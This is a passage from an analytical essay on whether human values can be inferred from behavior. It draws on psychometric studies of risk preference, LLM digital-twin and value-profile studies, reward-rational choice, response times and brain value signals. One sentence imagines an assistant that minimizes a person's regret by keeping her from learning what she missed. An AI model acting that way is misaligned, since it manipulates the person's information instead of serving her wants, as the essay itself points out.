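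Another test is to give the observers more data. If they disagree about Ruth because each has seen only a few of her choices, the disagreement should shrink as they see more. If they disagree because they have different priors over planners, it should stop shrinking once they all predict her equally well. For example, Ruth's two friends disagreed about whether she overestimates how much an evening coffee would keep her awake. Watching her make another hundred evening cups wouldn't bring them closer to agreement, but finding out how well she sleeps after a strong one might, because it is evidence about whether her belief is true. They would still have to agree that acting on a false belief is a mistake.

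Unfamiliar situations could also separate the two explanations. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* compares training a machine to recognize dogs, which have a fairly objective definition, with training it to recognize clickbait. Clickbait is roughly what people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see, so programmers who label examples of it are also judging other people's preferences. The essay describes these judgments as makeshift solutions left by evolution, with no single natural category behind them, and therefore predicts that they will go wrong in new circumstances and need repeated correction. If that is right, people who agree about today's clickbait should start to disagree when a new kind of media appears, even if they can all predict what users will click on. If wanting corresponds to a natural latent, they should agree about the new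 clickbait about as much as they would about whether an unfamiliar breed is a dog.

The existing evidence weakly favors shared priors. *The natural abstraction hypothesis* suggests that people can infer one another's values within a culture but may have more trouble across large cultural gaps, and that values are especially hard to infer from behavior without the inside view that humans have of themselves. The American and Indian explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann cite also differed systematically. We would expect both observations if agreement depended on shared assumptions. But outsiders may also be worse at predicting what people in another culture will do, in which case they haven't found the latent. The cross-cultural comparisons would be much stronger evidence if both groups predicted the behavior equally well but still disagreed about what the people wanted.

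## How much one kind of behavior reveals about another

Ruth's purchases, remarks and reactions agree with one another because we invented them that way. Psychologists have to measure whether real people's choices, statements and habits agree, and they usually report the results as correlations across many people. To compare those correlations with the redundancy condition, we first have to convert them to bits.

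### Correlations in bits

If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of ρ, the information that each carries about the other is

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

Tripling the correlation from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the information by about 18, from about 0.07 bits to about 1.2 bits.

| Correlation | Information shared (bits) | Chance that someone above average on one variable is above average on the other | Redundancy error of the best exact mediator (bits) |
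|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.003 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 60% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 67% | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 86% | 0.46 |

The last column uses the earlier result about exact mediators between two normally distributed observables. The errors are small for weak correlations only because the two variables have little information in common. Below a correlation of about 0.62, each variable alone leaves out more information about the mediator than the two variables have in common.

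Weak measures can add up, however. Suppose any two measures of the same kind have a correlation of r. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation between the average of k such measures and the average of another k:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0.2, averaging ten measures on each side raises the correlation to 0.71, and averaging 36 raises it to 0.9. The shared information rises from 0.03 bits for a single pair to 1.2 bits for the two groups of 36. Averaging also made thirty of Ruth's choices much more informative than one.

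From the formula we can conclude only that purchases will agree with more purchases, or remarks with more remarks. Suppose any two purchases have a correlation of r₁, any two remarks r₂, and a purchase and a remark r₁₂. As we add more of both, the correlation between the average purchase and the average remark rises toward a limit of r₁₂ / √(r₁r₂). If that limit is low, more data of the same two kinds won't make either kind a good guide to the other.

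### Thirty-nine measures of risk preference

Risk preference makes a good test because researchers measure it in three very different ways. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) used all three on 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, testing each person for a day. Participants gave 22 self-descriptions, such as how willing they were to take risks in general or how likely they were to go white-water rafting. They also did eight tasks, most of them for real money, which gave nine scores. In one task they chose between lotteries, and in another they decided how far to pump up a simulated balloon. Finally, they reported their risky habits on eight measures, including how often they smoked, drank and gambled.

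The table shows the average correlations, after Frey and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and study center.

| | Self-descriptions | Tasks | Reported habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Tasks | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reported habits | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

At a correlation of 0.06, learning that a woman took more risks than average in the balloon task would raise the chance that she rates herself above average for risk-taking from 50% to 52%. People's results on one task also barely matched their results on another. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost as they would if the ranks had been random.

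We can use these averages to estimate how much a larger battery could reveal. With unlimited self-descriptions and tasks, the correlation between people's average self-description score and their average task score would approach 0.06 / √(0.20 × 0.08), or about 0.47, which is 0.18 bits. For self-descriptions and reported habits, the limit is 0.69, or 0.46 bits. These estimates are rough because we treat all measures of one kind as interchangeable, but they suggest that self-descriptions could reveal a moderate amount about habits and much less about what people do in laboratory tasks.

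Frey and colleagues also found a general factor, a single latent behind many measures, like general intelligence behind different mental tests. This factor, which they called R, accounted for much of the variation in many self-descriptions and reported habits, but little or none in the tasks. When they repeated the analysis with a stricter rule for including measures, 13 of the 39 remained, and none was a task.

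R was also very stable. Among 109 people who repeated the whole battery six months later, the correlation between their two R values was 0.85, so knowing R on one occasion gives about 0.92 bits of information about R on the other. Individual measures were less stable, with average correlations of 0.68 for self-descriptions, 0.65 for habits and 0.46 for tasks. People therefore seem to have a lasting disposition that their self-descriptions and reported habits partly reveal. But it isn't redundant over all three kinds of behavior, because an observer who saw only the tasks would learn almost nothing about it.

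### Why the tasks disagree with the rest

Noise in the tasks could explain only part of their low correlation with other measures. If a person's score changes a lot from one session to the next, it can't correlate highly with anything else. Psychologists correct for this by dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Using the averages above, the correlation between self-descriptions and tasks would rise from 0.06 to about 0.11. When Frey and colleagues corrected each measure separately, the gap between the tasks and everything else persisted.

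Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger data set. Their paper, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 57 samples with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between self-descriptions, 0.21 between measures of habits and 0.20 between tasks, but about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Even if the correlation between a self-description and a task is 0.1, averaging an unlimited number of each would raise it only to about 0.35, which is equivalent to 0.09 bits of shared information.

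They estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for self-descriptions and 0.25 for tasks. Noise therefore hides some agreement, and correcting for it would raise a correlation of 0.1 between a self-description and a task to about 0.26. But reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how strongly pairs of measures agree. Whether both measures concerned the same area of life, such as smoking or investing, explained 11%, and whether they were the same kind of measure explained 7.5%.

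Bagaïni and colleagues treat self-descriptions as measures of attitudes, and the tasks and habits as measures of behavior. The weak correlations between them may therefore reflect the well-known gap between what people intend and what they do. But this gap can't fully explain them, because habits and tasks are both behavior and they don't agree with each other either.

If the self-descriptions and the tasks conflict, there is some reason to trust the self-descriptions. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them, while laboratory tasks correlated with those outside descriptions at about 0.1. This is good evidence that self-descriptions aren't pure invention, though acquaintances' descriptions aren't fully independent, since acquaintances have probably heard the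 people they describe talk about themselves.

The tasks may also measure things other than risk preference. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and numeracy described themselves as slightly more tolerant of risk. On average, the tasks showed no such link, but results varied widely from task to task, and differences in how the tasks presented the choice could explain much of that variation. Frey and colleagues suggest that people may construct a preference to suit each task, as the anchoring experiments imply, or that the payments are too small for people to show how they really feel about risk.

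Ruth's taste in coffee may be easier to recover than her appetite for risk, because "risk" covers smoking, investing and driving too fast, and a person could reasonably like one and hate another. Narrow habits can also be very steady. Bagaïni and colleagues put the reliability of reports about smoking at 0.91, compared with 0.18 for reports about unethical behavior. Their results are therefore strong evidence against a single broad preference that shows up in every kind of risky behavior, but much weaker evidence against narrow preferences.

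### Predicting a person's answers

Correlations between pairs of measures can miss information that is spread over many answers. A language model can use all of someone's answers at once, including things they mention in passing. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as the interviewee would.

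On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, the models gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second for each person and averaging the results gives a normalized accuracy of 85%, the study's best-known result.

Models that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same scale, so much of that accuracy didn't come from the interviews. A predictor could also be more accurate than a person is consistent with herself. In the earlier example, where each of Ruth's choices matches her preference with probability 0.8, two of her choices agree only 68% of the time, but an observer who knows her preference predicts her next choice correctly 80% of the time. A normalized accuracy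 of 85% can therefore leave more room for improvement than it seems to.

In a revised version of the study, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added people's survey answers to their interviews. The model's answers then matched each person's about 73% of the time, while people who repeated the survey matched their own earlier answers about 80% of the time.

But the extra information didn't help the model predict choices in games where people divided or risked real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone. Always guessing the average choice gave an error of 0.28. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. What people said about themselves predicted their other statements well but what they did for money poorly, which is the same divide that Frey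 and colleagues found.

The model could be the cause of the poor results. Park and colleagues attribute them to its tendency to portray people as too rational, choosing whatever earns the most. When they trained a different model directly on people's choices, its error fell to 0.24 with interviews and surveys, but it was 0.25 with demographics alone, and both versions gave nearly everyone the same answer. The interviews may still contain useful information that neither model could extract.

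### Digital twins

Researchers call a model of a specific person a digital twin. The public data set *Twin-2K-500* (2025) contains over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, some of which were repeated to check how consistent people are. Across 17 tasks, people reproduced their own earlier answers with about 82% accuracy. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from these data with six language models, whose accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%.

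A twin can score this well while capturing little about the person it represents. If nearly everyone prefers fresh coffee to stale, a twin that always predicts this preference will be right about nearly everyone. Zhang and Ma therefore calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers in two ways. Across the questions that one person answered, the correlation was medium to large. Across the people who answered one question, which is the only one of the two measures that shows whether a twin can tell people apart, it was mostly below 0.3, and for about half the tasks it was no better than a random baseline.

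*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the most demanding test so far. People from the same data set took part in 19 new studies, whose material the language models were less likely to have seen. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
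|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model's answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 0.03 bits of mutual information if we treat the answers as roughly normal, so 500 earlier answers helped only slightly to distinguish people from one another. Peng and colleagues explain how twins can get better at distinguishing people with almost no gain in accuracy. If two people would answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale, twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while more detailed twins might answer 3 and 5. The more detailed twins put the two people in the right order, but each is still off by one point.

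People's inconsistency can't explain most of this shortfall. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that noise in human answers limits how well any twin can predict them. If errors are independent, as is usually assumed, a predictor's correlation with people's answers can't exceed the square root of the correlation between those answers and the same people's answers on a retest. For 0.2 to be the limit, the retest correlation would have to be only 0.04.

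The twins' scores set only a lower bound on what the earlier answers reveal, because a better method might find more. Peng and colleagues tried several other language models without much improvement, but *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* warns against treating the scores of particular systems as a limit for all twins.

The twins' errors also resemble the problem of the unknown planner. In one task that Zhang and Ma used, the best strategy is always to pick the more likely outcome. Only 30% of people did so, while all the models did it every time. Peng and colleagues likewise found that twins often showed more knowledge and made better choices than the people they modeled. A twin that gets someone's preferences right will still predict her behavior badly if it assumes a planner that doesn't make her mistakes.

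### How much a short description retains

If a few sentences about a person's values, drawn from her past behavior, predict her next choice as well as the full record does, they account for the connection between her past and future behavior. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this. They gave one language model some of a person's past ratings, for example of whether a comment was hateful, and asked it to describe the values behind them. They then trained another model to predict the person's other ratings from this "value profile".

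Sorensen and colleagues measured information by how much it improved predictions. If a model with no information about Ruth gives her actual rating a probability of 0.5, and a model given her past ratings gives it 0.6, the past ratings provided log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.26 bits. If a model given only her profile gives it 0.57, the profile provided 0.19 bits, about 72% of the information in the past ratings. They averaged this over many people and ratings. In all four of their large data sets, the profiles written by the best model retained over 70% of the information in the past ratings.

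The missing part, up to 30%, is a mediation error. The profile depends only on the past ratings, and it leaves out some of what those ratings reveal about the next one. This is only the error that the trained models could detect, and a better predictor might find more. The profiles also left out some of what demographics reveal, since profiles and demographics together generally predicted better than either alone.

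The profile could retain 70% of the information and still reveal little about the person, because there may have been little information to begin with. The past and future ratings also came from the same task, so the result shows that ratings can predict more ratings, but not that they can predict purchases. Nor does it establish redundancy. Researchers could test for that by writing one profile from half of someone's ratings and another from the rest, then checking whether the two profiles match.

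Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. For ratings of toxic chatbot conversations, two groups retained 60% of the information in people's past ratings, and for American political opinions two groups retained 51%. In both cases, eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. For hate speech and moral judgments, the groups retained much less. So on some subjects, a latent with only two values can capture much of this information. In the political survey, the latent may mostly reflect which political side someone is on, since party affiliation was also a strong predictor.

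### What remains once the general factor is known

R, the general factor in Frey and colleagues' study, allows a similar test for risk. If R mediated between the measures, any two of them would be uncorrelated among people with the same value of R. But some pairs were still correlated, and Frey and colleagues needed seven further factors, each unrelated to R, to account for those correlations. For example, smoking and drinking shared one factor, and several kinds of lottery choice shared another.

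All the factors together explained 31% of the variation in the measures, and R accounted for 61% of that. So R explained about 19% of the total and the other factors about 12%. Two measures that match these averages and share one of the other factors would have a correlation of 0.31, or 0.07 bits of shared information. Among people with the same R, the correlation falls to about 0.15, or 0.016 bits, so about a fifth of the shared information remains.

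Averaging many measures can increase the agreement that R doesn't account for. Suppose one observer has many reports of Ruth's drinking and smoking in her thirties and another has many from her forties. If the health factor lasts, both will learn it almost exactly, and R won't account for any of that agreement. A latent that did would have to include the health factor as well as R. Such a latent might be natural for these two groups of reports, but her investments would reveal only part of it.

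Some of what remains may have nothing to do with preferences. Many people have a response style, such as choosing high numbers on any scale. Suppose a preference accounts for 20% of the variation in each questionnaire item, response style for another 20%, and independent errors for the remaining 60%. Two items then correlate at 0.4 overall and still at 0.25 among people with the same preference. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging enough items would make the questionnaire almost perfectly reliable. But the average would reflect the preference and the response style equally, so even an unlimited number of items would provide only half a bit of information about the preference.

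R could contain something like this, because it comes almost entirely from self-reports. Two measurements of the same kind can also agree for other reasons, such as a person's wish to appear consistent. That would help explain why Bagaïni and colleagues found much higher correlations within each kind of measure than between kinds.

Still, shared method probably isn't the whole explanation. Reports of smoking and drinking are self-reports too, but in the meta-analysis their average correlation with self-descriptions was only about 0.1. We would expect a higher figure if people's general way of answering questions strongly affected everything they reported. The order of the tests doesn't explain R either. Frey and colleagues gave the measures in a fixed order, which could make neighboring ones agree, but the tasks were also next to each other and hardly agreed. Acquaintances' descriptions of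 a person's impulsivity, which that person's response style can't affect, agree moderately well with the person's own.

Language models can make people look more coherent than they are. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between two of a person's survey attitudes was only 0.12, and the strongest common component accounted for 14% of the variation. When the model was given only people's demographics, its answers had an average correlation of 0.36, and the strongest component accounted for 43%. With interviews and surveys, the figures fell to 0.21 and 24%, still higher than in the real data. An observer who studied simulated people would therefore overestimate how much one attitude reveals about another, and might find a general latent that is much weaker in real people.

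### Values and surface features

A clear pattern in behavior can also fit two different preferences. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options and who, by coincidence, are all family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she values having a say in her treatment, or that she likes family doctors. The two traits always occur together in her choices so far, so as latents they are isomorphic until she chooses a doctor with only one of them.

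The benchmark tests whether language models attribute a user's choices to values or to surface features such as formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues invented users who repeatedly chose between two AI assistants. In one case, the user always chose an assistant that avoided harming people and used formal language over one that put fairness first and used informal language. The model saw up to 40 such choices and then had to predict a new one, in which the harm-avoiding assistant was informal and the fair one formal.

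Nine models followed the value in only 30% of these predictions on average, and followed the surface feature in the rest. Every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. More examples made almost no difference, which makes sense because each example fitted both explanations equally well. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

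When Ashkinaze and colleagues named the values and surface features, the models accurately matched them to the options, so their difficulty seems to be in working out from a series of choices that a value might be responsible. The rate also varied by value, at 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

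It is harder to say whether the models were making a mistake. The examples contained no evidence for the value over the surface feature, and the users were invented, so there was no fact about what they really wanted. If most people care about an assistant's tone, a model that predicts from tone by default would be right to do so. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable. The benchmark measures the models' prior, the assumption they fall back on when the choices fit two explanations.

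The study leaves open what people would do with the same examples. The researchers did test people, but on easier questions. When they told participants what a user valued, the participants predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. But the participants didn't have to infer the value, and the surface feature didn't conflict with it. Other participants could usually tell values from surface preferences when they had definitions of both, which suggests that people share the distinction but doesn't show that they would rely on it when predicting a stranger's choices.

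The benchmark also doesn't show how often people's own choices follow their values when a surface feature points the other way. To find out, researchers could ask real patients to choose between a family doctor who rushes and a specialist who takes time to explain. If most patients chose the specialist, the models' prior would predict their choices poorly. If patients were evenly divided, an assistant would have to ask each patient or watch her choose.

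## What statements, response times and brain signals can add

Ruth's observer could ask her whether she likes strong coffee, time how long she takes to choose it, or record her brain activity while she decides. Each would provide evidence missing from a list of her purchases. But her answers and hesitations are part of her policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. A brain recording can reveal something that the policy doesn't contain, because two people with the same policy could have different brains. The observer would still have to decide which signal in the brain represents what Ruth wants.

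New evidence can separate preferences from planning only if the observer makes a normative assumption about how that evidence relates to the reward. According to the essay *Normative assumptions*, the observer can build this assumption into the prior or apply it as an extra update after each observation. Both methods give the same results, but one may be much easier to compute.

No observation could confirm such an assumption, so the essay treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward, and the only question is whether we judge the definition to be a good one. A commenter objected that this takes for granted that there are no independent facts about value. Someone who believes in such facts could use the same assumptions as fallible evidence of them. The calculations wouldn't change, but she could say that an assumption everyone accepts is false.

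### Regret and other statements

People often feel regret when things turn out differently from what they wanted. *Normative assumptions* therefore considers the assumption that expressions of regret are accurate. In its example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone.

Let a be how much more she values the sword than the phone. Her words are also actions, so they can have their own rewards. Let s be how much more rewarding it is for her to say "happy" than "unhappy" after getting the sword, and t the same difference after getting the phone. If she is fully rational, her behavior implies s ≥ 0 ≥ t. If she always takes the least rewarding action, it implies s ≤ 0 ≤ t. Neither case constrains a, because chance decided which gift she got. The assumption about regret adds a ≥ 0, so she wants the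 sword at least as much as the phone.

She could still be irrational, for example if she wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails completely at lying. Letting her influence which gift she gets would help. If she tries to get the sword and then says she is happy with it, the simplest explanation is that she both acts and speaks rationally. She could also act rationally and speak irrationally, but that requires a more complex planner, and repeating the experiment in different forms would count further against it. So once the observer trusts her regret, simplicity can help distinguish a reward function from its reverse, which it couldn't do before.

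Regret is imperfect evidence because people aren't always sincere about it. Someone who unwraps a present from a beloved but formal relative will probably say she is happy whatever the present is. One commenter imagines a person who regrets every choice, so her regret carries no information about what she wants. The observer needs a rule for when to trust regret, and if the rule has to be complicated, it is again hard to separate values from biases by favoring simple explanations. An assistant that relied on regret alone might also just minimize it, for example by making sure Ruth never found out what she had missed.

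Asking people whether they are sincere has a similar problem. A sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, considers training a machine on a database of statements that people have labeled as true or misleading. The labels are statements too, so they can also mislead, and if other people supply them, the machine will learn those people's biases. The sequel suggests choosing the emotions and stories about ourselves that we think matter, training the machine to recognize them, and only then letting it interpret people's answers. It notes that these categories also come from people, and that different cultures would choose different ones.

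The sequel also discusses why nearly everyone regards anchoring as a bias. Suppose a shopper offers more for a product because she heard a high random number, because the seller complimented her privately, or because the seller complimented her in an exchange that will be broadcast. The sequel would class the first case as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. Her offer rises in every case, but the judgments differ because we think her reputation should matter to her and a random number shouldn't. A commenter points out that if someone enjoyed being anchored, paying extra for it would be like buying any other pleasure.

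What people say about themselves can still be very useful for prediction. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that infers a profile of each person's preferences and lets the person edit it. The edits made the profiles more accurate, so people knew something about themselves that the method had missed. Participants also preferred the method's profiles in head-to-head comparisons, but this is evidence about what they want only if people can recognize their own preferences, and the choice blindness experiments give some reason to doubt that they can.

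In ordinary life it may not matter much which source an observer trusts, since someone who likes strong coffee will usually buy it, praise it and regret running out. The essay *why we need a theory of human values* warns that in extreme situations, choices, statements and regret could all suggest different preferences. It argues that asking which one to follow would then be the wrong question, because the three would no longer be correlated with each other, "let alone with some fundamental measure of human values".

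### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating many kinds of evidence as choices that follow the noisy-choice rule, and assume that one reward function guides them all. An observer has to specify the options the person was choosing among and what each option would mean for the robot's behavior (its "grounding").

| Signal | Options the person has | What each option stands for |
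|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two courses of action on offer | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every course of action she could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | The robot stops where it is, or carries on |

An option's reward is the reward of the behavior it stands for. A coefficient β, which is one divided by the noise level introduced earlier, sets how reliably people choose the option with the higher reward.

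A signal's meaning can depend on what other options the person had. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey literally by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have told it to, so the instruction suggests that she wants it to go somewhere by another route. The scheme also covers evidence that nobody meant to provide. If a carpet is pristine even though walking across it would be a shortcut, the people who live there have probably been avoiding it, and a robot should avoid it too.

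Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the signals are independent given the reward. This is the mediation condition with the reward as the latent. Suppose an observer thinks Ruth is equally likely to prefer strong or weak coffee. The kind she prefers has a reward of 1, the other kind −1 and no coffee 0, and β is 1. She picks strong over weak, which multiplies the odds that she prefers strong by e², or about 7.4. Later a machine starts making her a weak cup and she switches it off, which multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, bringing them to about 20 to 1.

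If Ruth switched the machine off because the phone rang and she couldn't hear the caller, she was choosing between noise and quiet, and the second multiplication was a mistake. Jeon and colleagues recognize that an observer can be wrong about unstated options. They also warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand. The independence assumption can also fail, since a bad mood might affect both what Ruth chooses and how quickly she loses patience with the machine.

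The scheme also assumes that β is positive. If β were −1, the same two actions would imply odds of 20 to 1 that Ruth prefers weak coffee. More signals with the same reversed sign would make an observer who assumed β was positive more confident of the wrong answer. But an observer with good reason to trust one kind of signal, such as regret, could use it to check the direction of the others.

In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative signal when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining what it had already learned. A person's choice of signal may also be informative. If she switches a robot off when she could have corrected it, she probably thinks a correction wouldn't have been enough.

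### How long a choice takes

An observer who is sure that Ruth always picks what she likes better at that moment can still be wrong about what she prefers on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from a result already known to specialists, that nothing can be inferred about people's average preferences from choice frequencies without an assumption about how the noise in their evaluations is distributed.

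In their example, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of $20. Her attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, and she takes the gamble 40% of the time. An observer who assumed the noise was symmetric would conclude that she prefers the certain dollar. But when she favors the gamble, she tends to favor it by more than she favors the dollar at other times. So on average the gamble is worth about 0.05 more to her, on a scale where the certain dollar is worth 1.

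Response times can reveal this kind of asymmetry if people decide faster when the difference between the options is larger. The pattern is very well established for questions with a right answer, such as which of two numbers is larger. Researchers have also found it in choices between colors, gambles and delayed payments.

Suppose Ruth chooses between strong and weak coffee a hundred times, and her choices follow one of two patterns.

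| Pattern | Strong | Weak | What the observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak choices are slow | 60 times, 1 second each | 40 times, 2 seconds each | She prefers strong |
| Weak choices are fast | 60 times, 2 seconds each | 40 times, half a second each | Nothing yet |

In the first pattern, she chooses strong more often and also faster. The differences in favor of strong must therefore be larger as well as more frequent, so the average favors strong. The observer can conclude this without knowing exactly how speed depends on the difference.

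In the second pattern, the result does depend on how large a difference a half-second choice indicates. If a half-second choice indicates a difference of 2 and a two-second choice a difference of 0.5, her average difference is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5, in favor of weak. If the half-second choice indicates a difference of only 0.6 and the two-second choice still indicates 0.5, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06, in favor of strong.

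The general condition is that, for every time t,

P(she chooses strong by time t) ≥ P(she chooses weak by time t).

To see why this is enough, let V be the momentary difference in reward between strong and weak. Its average is

E[V] = ∫ [P(V > z) − P(V < −z)] dz,

where z runs from zero to infinity. Choices made before a given time are the ones where the difference exceeds some size z, so the condition makes the bracket at least zero for every z. The average then can't favor weak coffee.

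Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the noise is symmetric, as most economic models assume, the test's condition holds whenever the person has the preference. An observer who uses the test instead of assuming symmetry therefore loses nothing when the noise is symmetric, and avoids the mistake in the gambling example when it isn't. The test may also help when the framing of the options changes a person's choices, because one version of the question may satisfy the condition while the other doesn't.

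An observer who assumes symmetry can also use response times to rank options that the person has never compared. Suppose Ruth usually chooses strong coffee over both weak coffee and tea, but takes longer to do so when the alternative is weak coffee. Weak coffee is then probably closer to strong in her estimation, so she prefers it to tea. For each pair, if she chooses strong with probability p, the observer should find the time by which she has made a fraction (1 − p)/p of her strong choices, and compare these times rather than the averages. For example, if she chooses strong over tea 80% of the time, this is the time by which she has made the fastest quarter of her strong choices.

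Random variation in the speed of Ruth's responses does little harm if it is unrelated to how she evaluates the options. A habit could do more harm, because if she reaches for the same jar every morning without thinking, her choice will be fast even if she barely cares which coffee she gets. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses can complicate the relationship between speed and preference.

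Even if the relationship between speed and preference holds perfectly, speed reflects only how strongly someone prefers one option to the other, not which one she prefers. Someone who always took what she liked less, and did so faster when the difference was larger, would make the same choices at the same speeds as someone with the opposite preferences who always took what she liked more. Response times can separate preferences from noise, but the observer still has to assume that people choose what they like. The method also assumes that the noise averages out to zero, so it would count a bias that always favored one option as part of the preference.

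### Looking inside

Another approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate in an appendix, is to look at how a person reaches her decision. They return to the poker player who calls, either because she wants the money or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In another, she estimates it from her opponent's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Both procedures make her call in this hand, but anyone who reads them would say that she wants to win in the first and lose in the second.

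That reading relies on the names of the variables. If the quantity labeled "chance of winning" in the second procedure were really her chance of losing, she would be trying to win. Brain signals have no labels, so an observer has to work out what each one stands for. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this as the old problem of how symbols get their meaning.

Neuroscientists have found a good candidate for a value signal. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some cells responded to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others to the value of the juice the monkey chose. Their activity didn't depend on where the juices appeared on the screen or which way the monkey had to look.

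In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues stimulated the same area to test whether such cells influence the choice, which recordings alone can't show. A weak current increased the apparent value of individual offers and shifted the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction, while a strong current made their choices more erratic. This is evidence that a value signal helps to cause choices, and much better evidence than a correlation would be. It also counts against the indifferent decomposition as a description of these monkeys, since a planner that ignores rewards wouldn't respond to a change in them.

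But the researchers inferred each juice's value from the monkeys' choices. If a monkey took one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple, they would count a drop of grape as three times as valuable. Calling the signal "value" therefore assumes that monkeys choose what they value. An observer who thought monkeys pursue what they dislike could call the same signal "aversion" and predict the same effects of stimulation.

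Most people would reasonably reject that label, but a signal that drives choice can still conflict with other signs of what someone wants. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that increasing dopamine activity in rats' brains can make them work harder for sugar without increasing their signs of enjoyment when they taste it. An observer would have to decide whether the effort or the enjoyment was better evidence of the rats' preferences.

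In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a medical case that raises the same question about a person. A woman with an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain came to stimulate herself throughout the day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Recording the signal that drove her to use it would help explain her behavior. It wouldn't settle whether she wanted her family to give it back, because that depends on how much weight her pleas should have against her demands. Wentworth and Lorell view values as what best compresses reward signals. On that view, the stimulation might count as interference, but she could also have valued the sensation.

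### Interpreting a stranger

The philosopher Donald Davidson worked on a version of this problem in the 1970s. He asked how someone could understand a speaker whose language and beliefs are both unknown. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl", a similar kind of boat. He may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use the word differently from you. His choice of word depends on both what he believes and what he means by it, so you can't work out either without assuming something about the other.

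Davidson compared this to the problem of separating beliefs from desires, for which Frank Ramsey had proposed a method in 1926. Suppose Ruth prefers strong coffee to tea, and an observer offers her two gambles on an event she doesn't otherwise care about. One gives her strong coffee if the event happens and tea if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. If S and T are her rewards for strong coffee and tea, and q is her probability for the event, she is indifferent between the gambles when

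qS + (1 − q)T = (1 − q)S + qT.

Since S and T differ, q must be one half. The observer can then use that event in other gambles to measure her rewards, and use those rewards to measure her other beliefs. The method works only if she maximizes her expected reward or does something equally predictable. A person who minimized it would also be indifferent between the same two gambles.

Davidson's solution for speech was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. If your companion can clearly see the boat and generally knows about boats, he probably uses the word differently from you.

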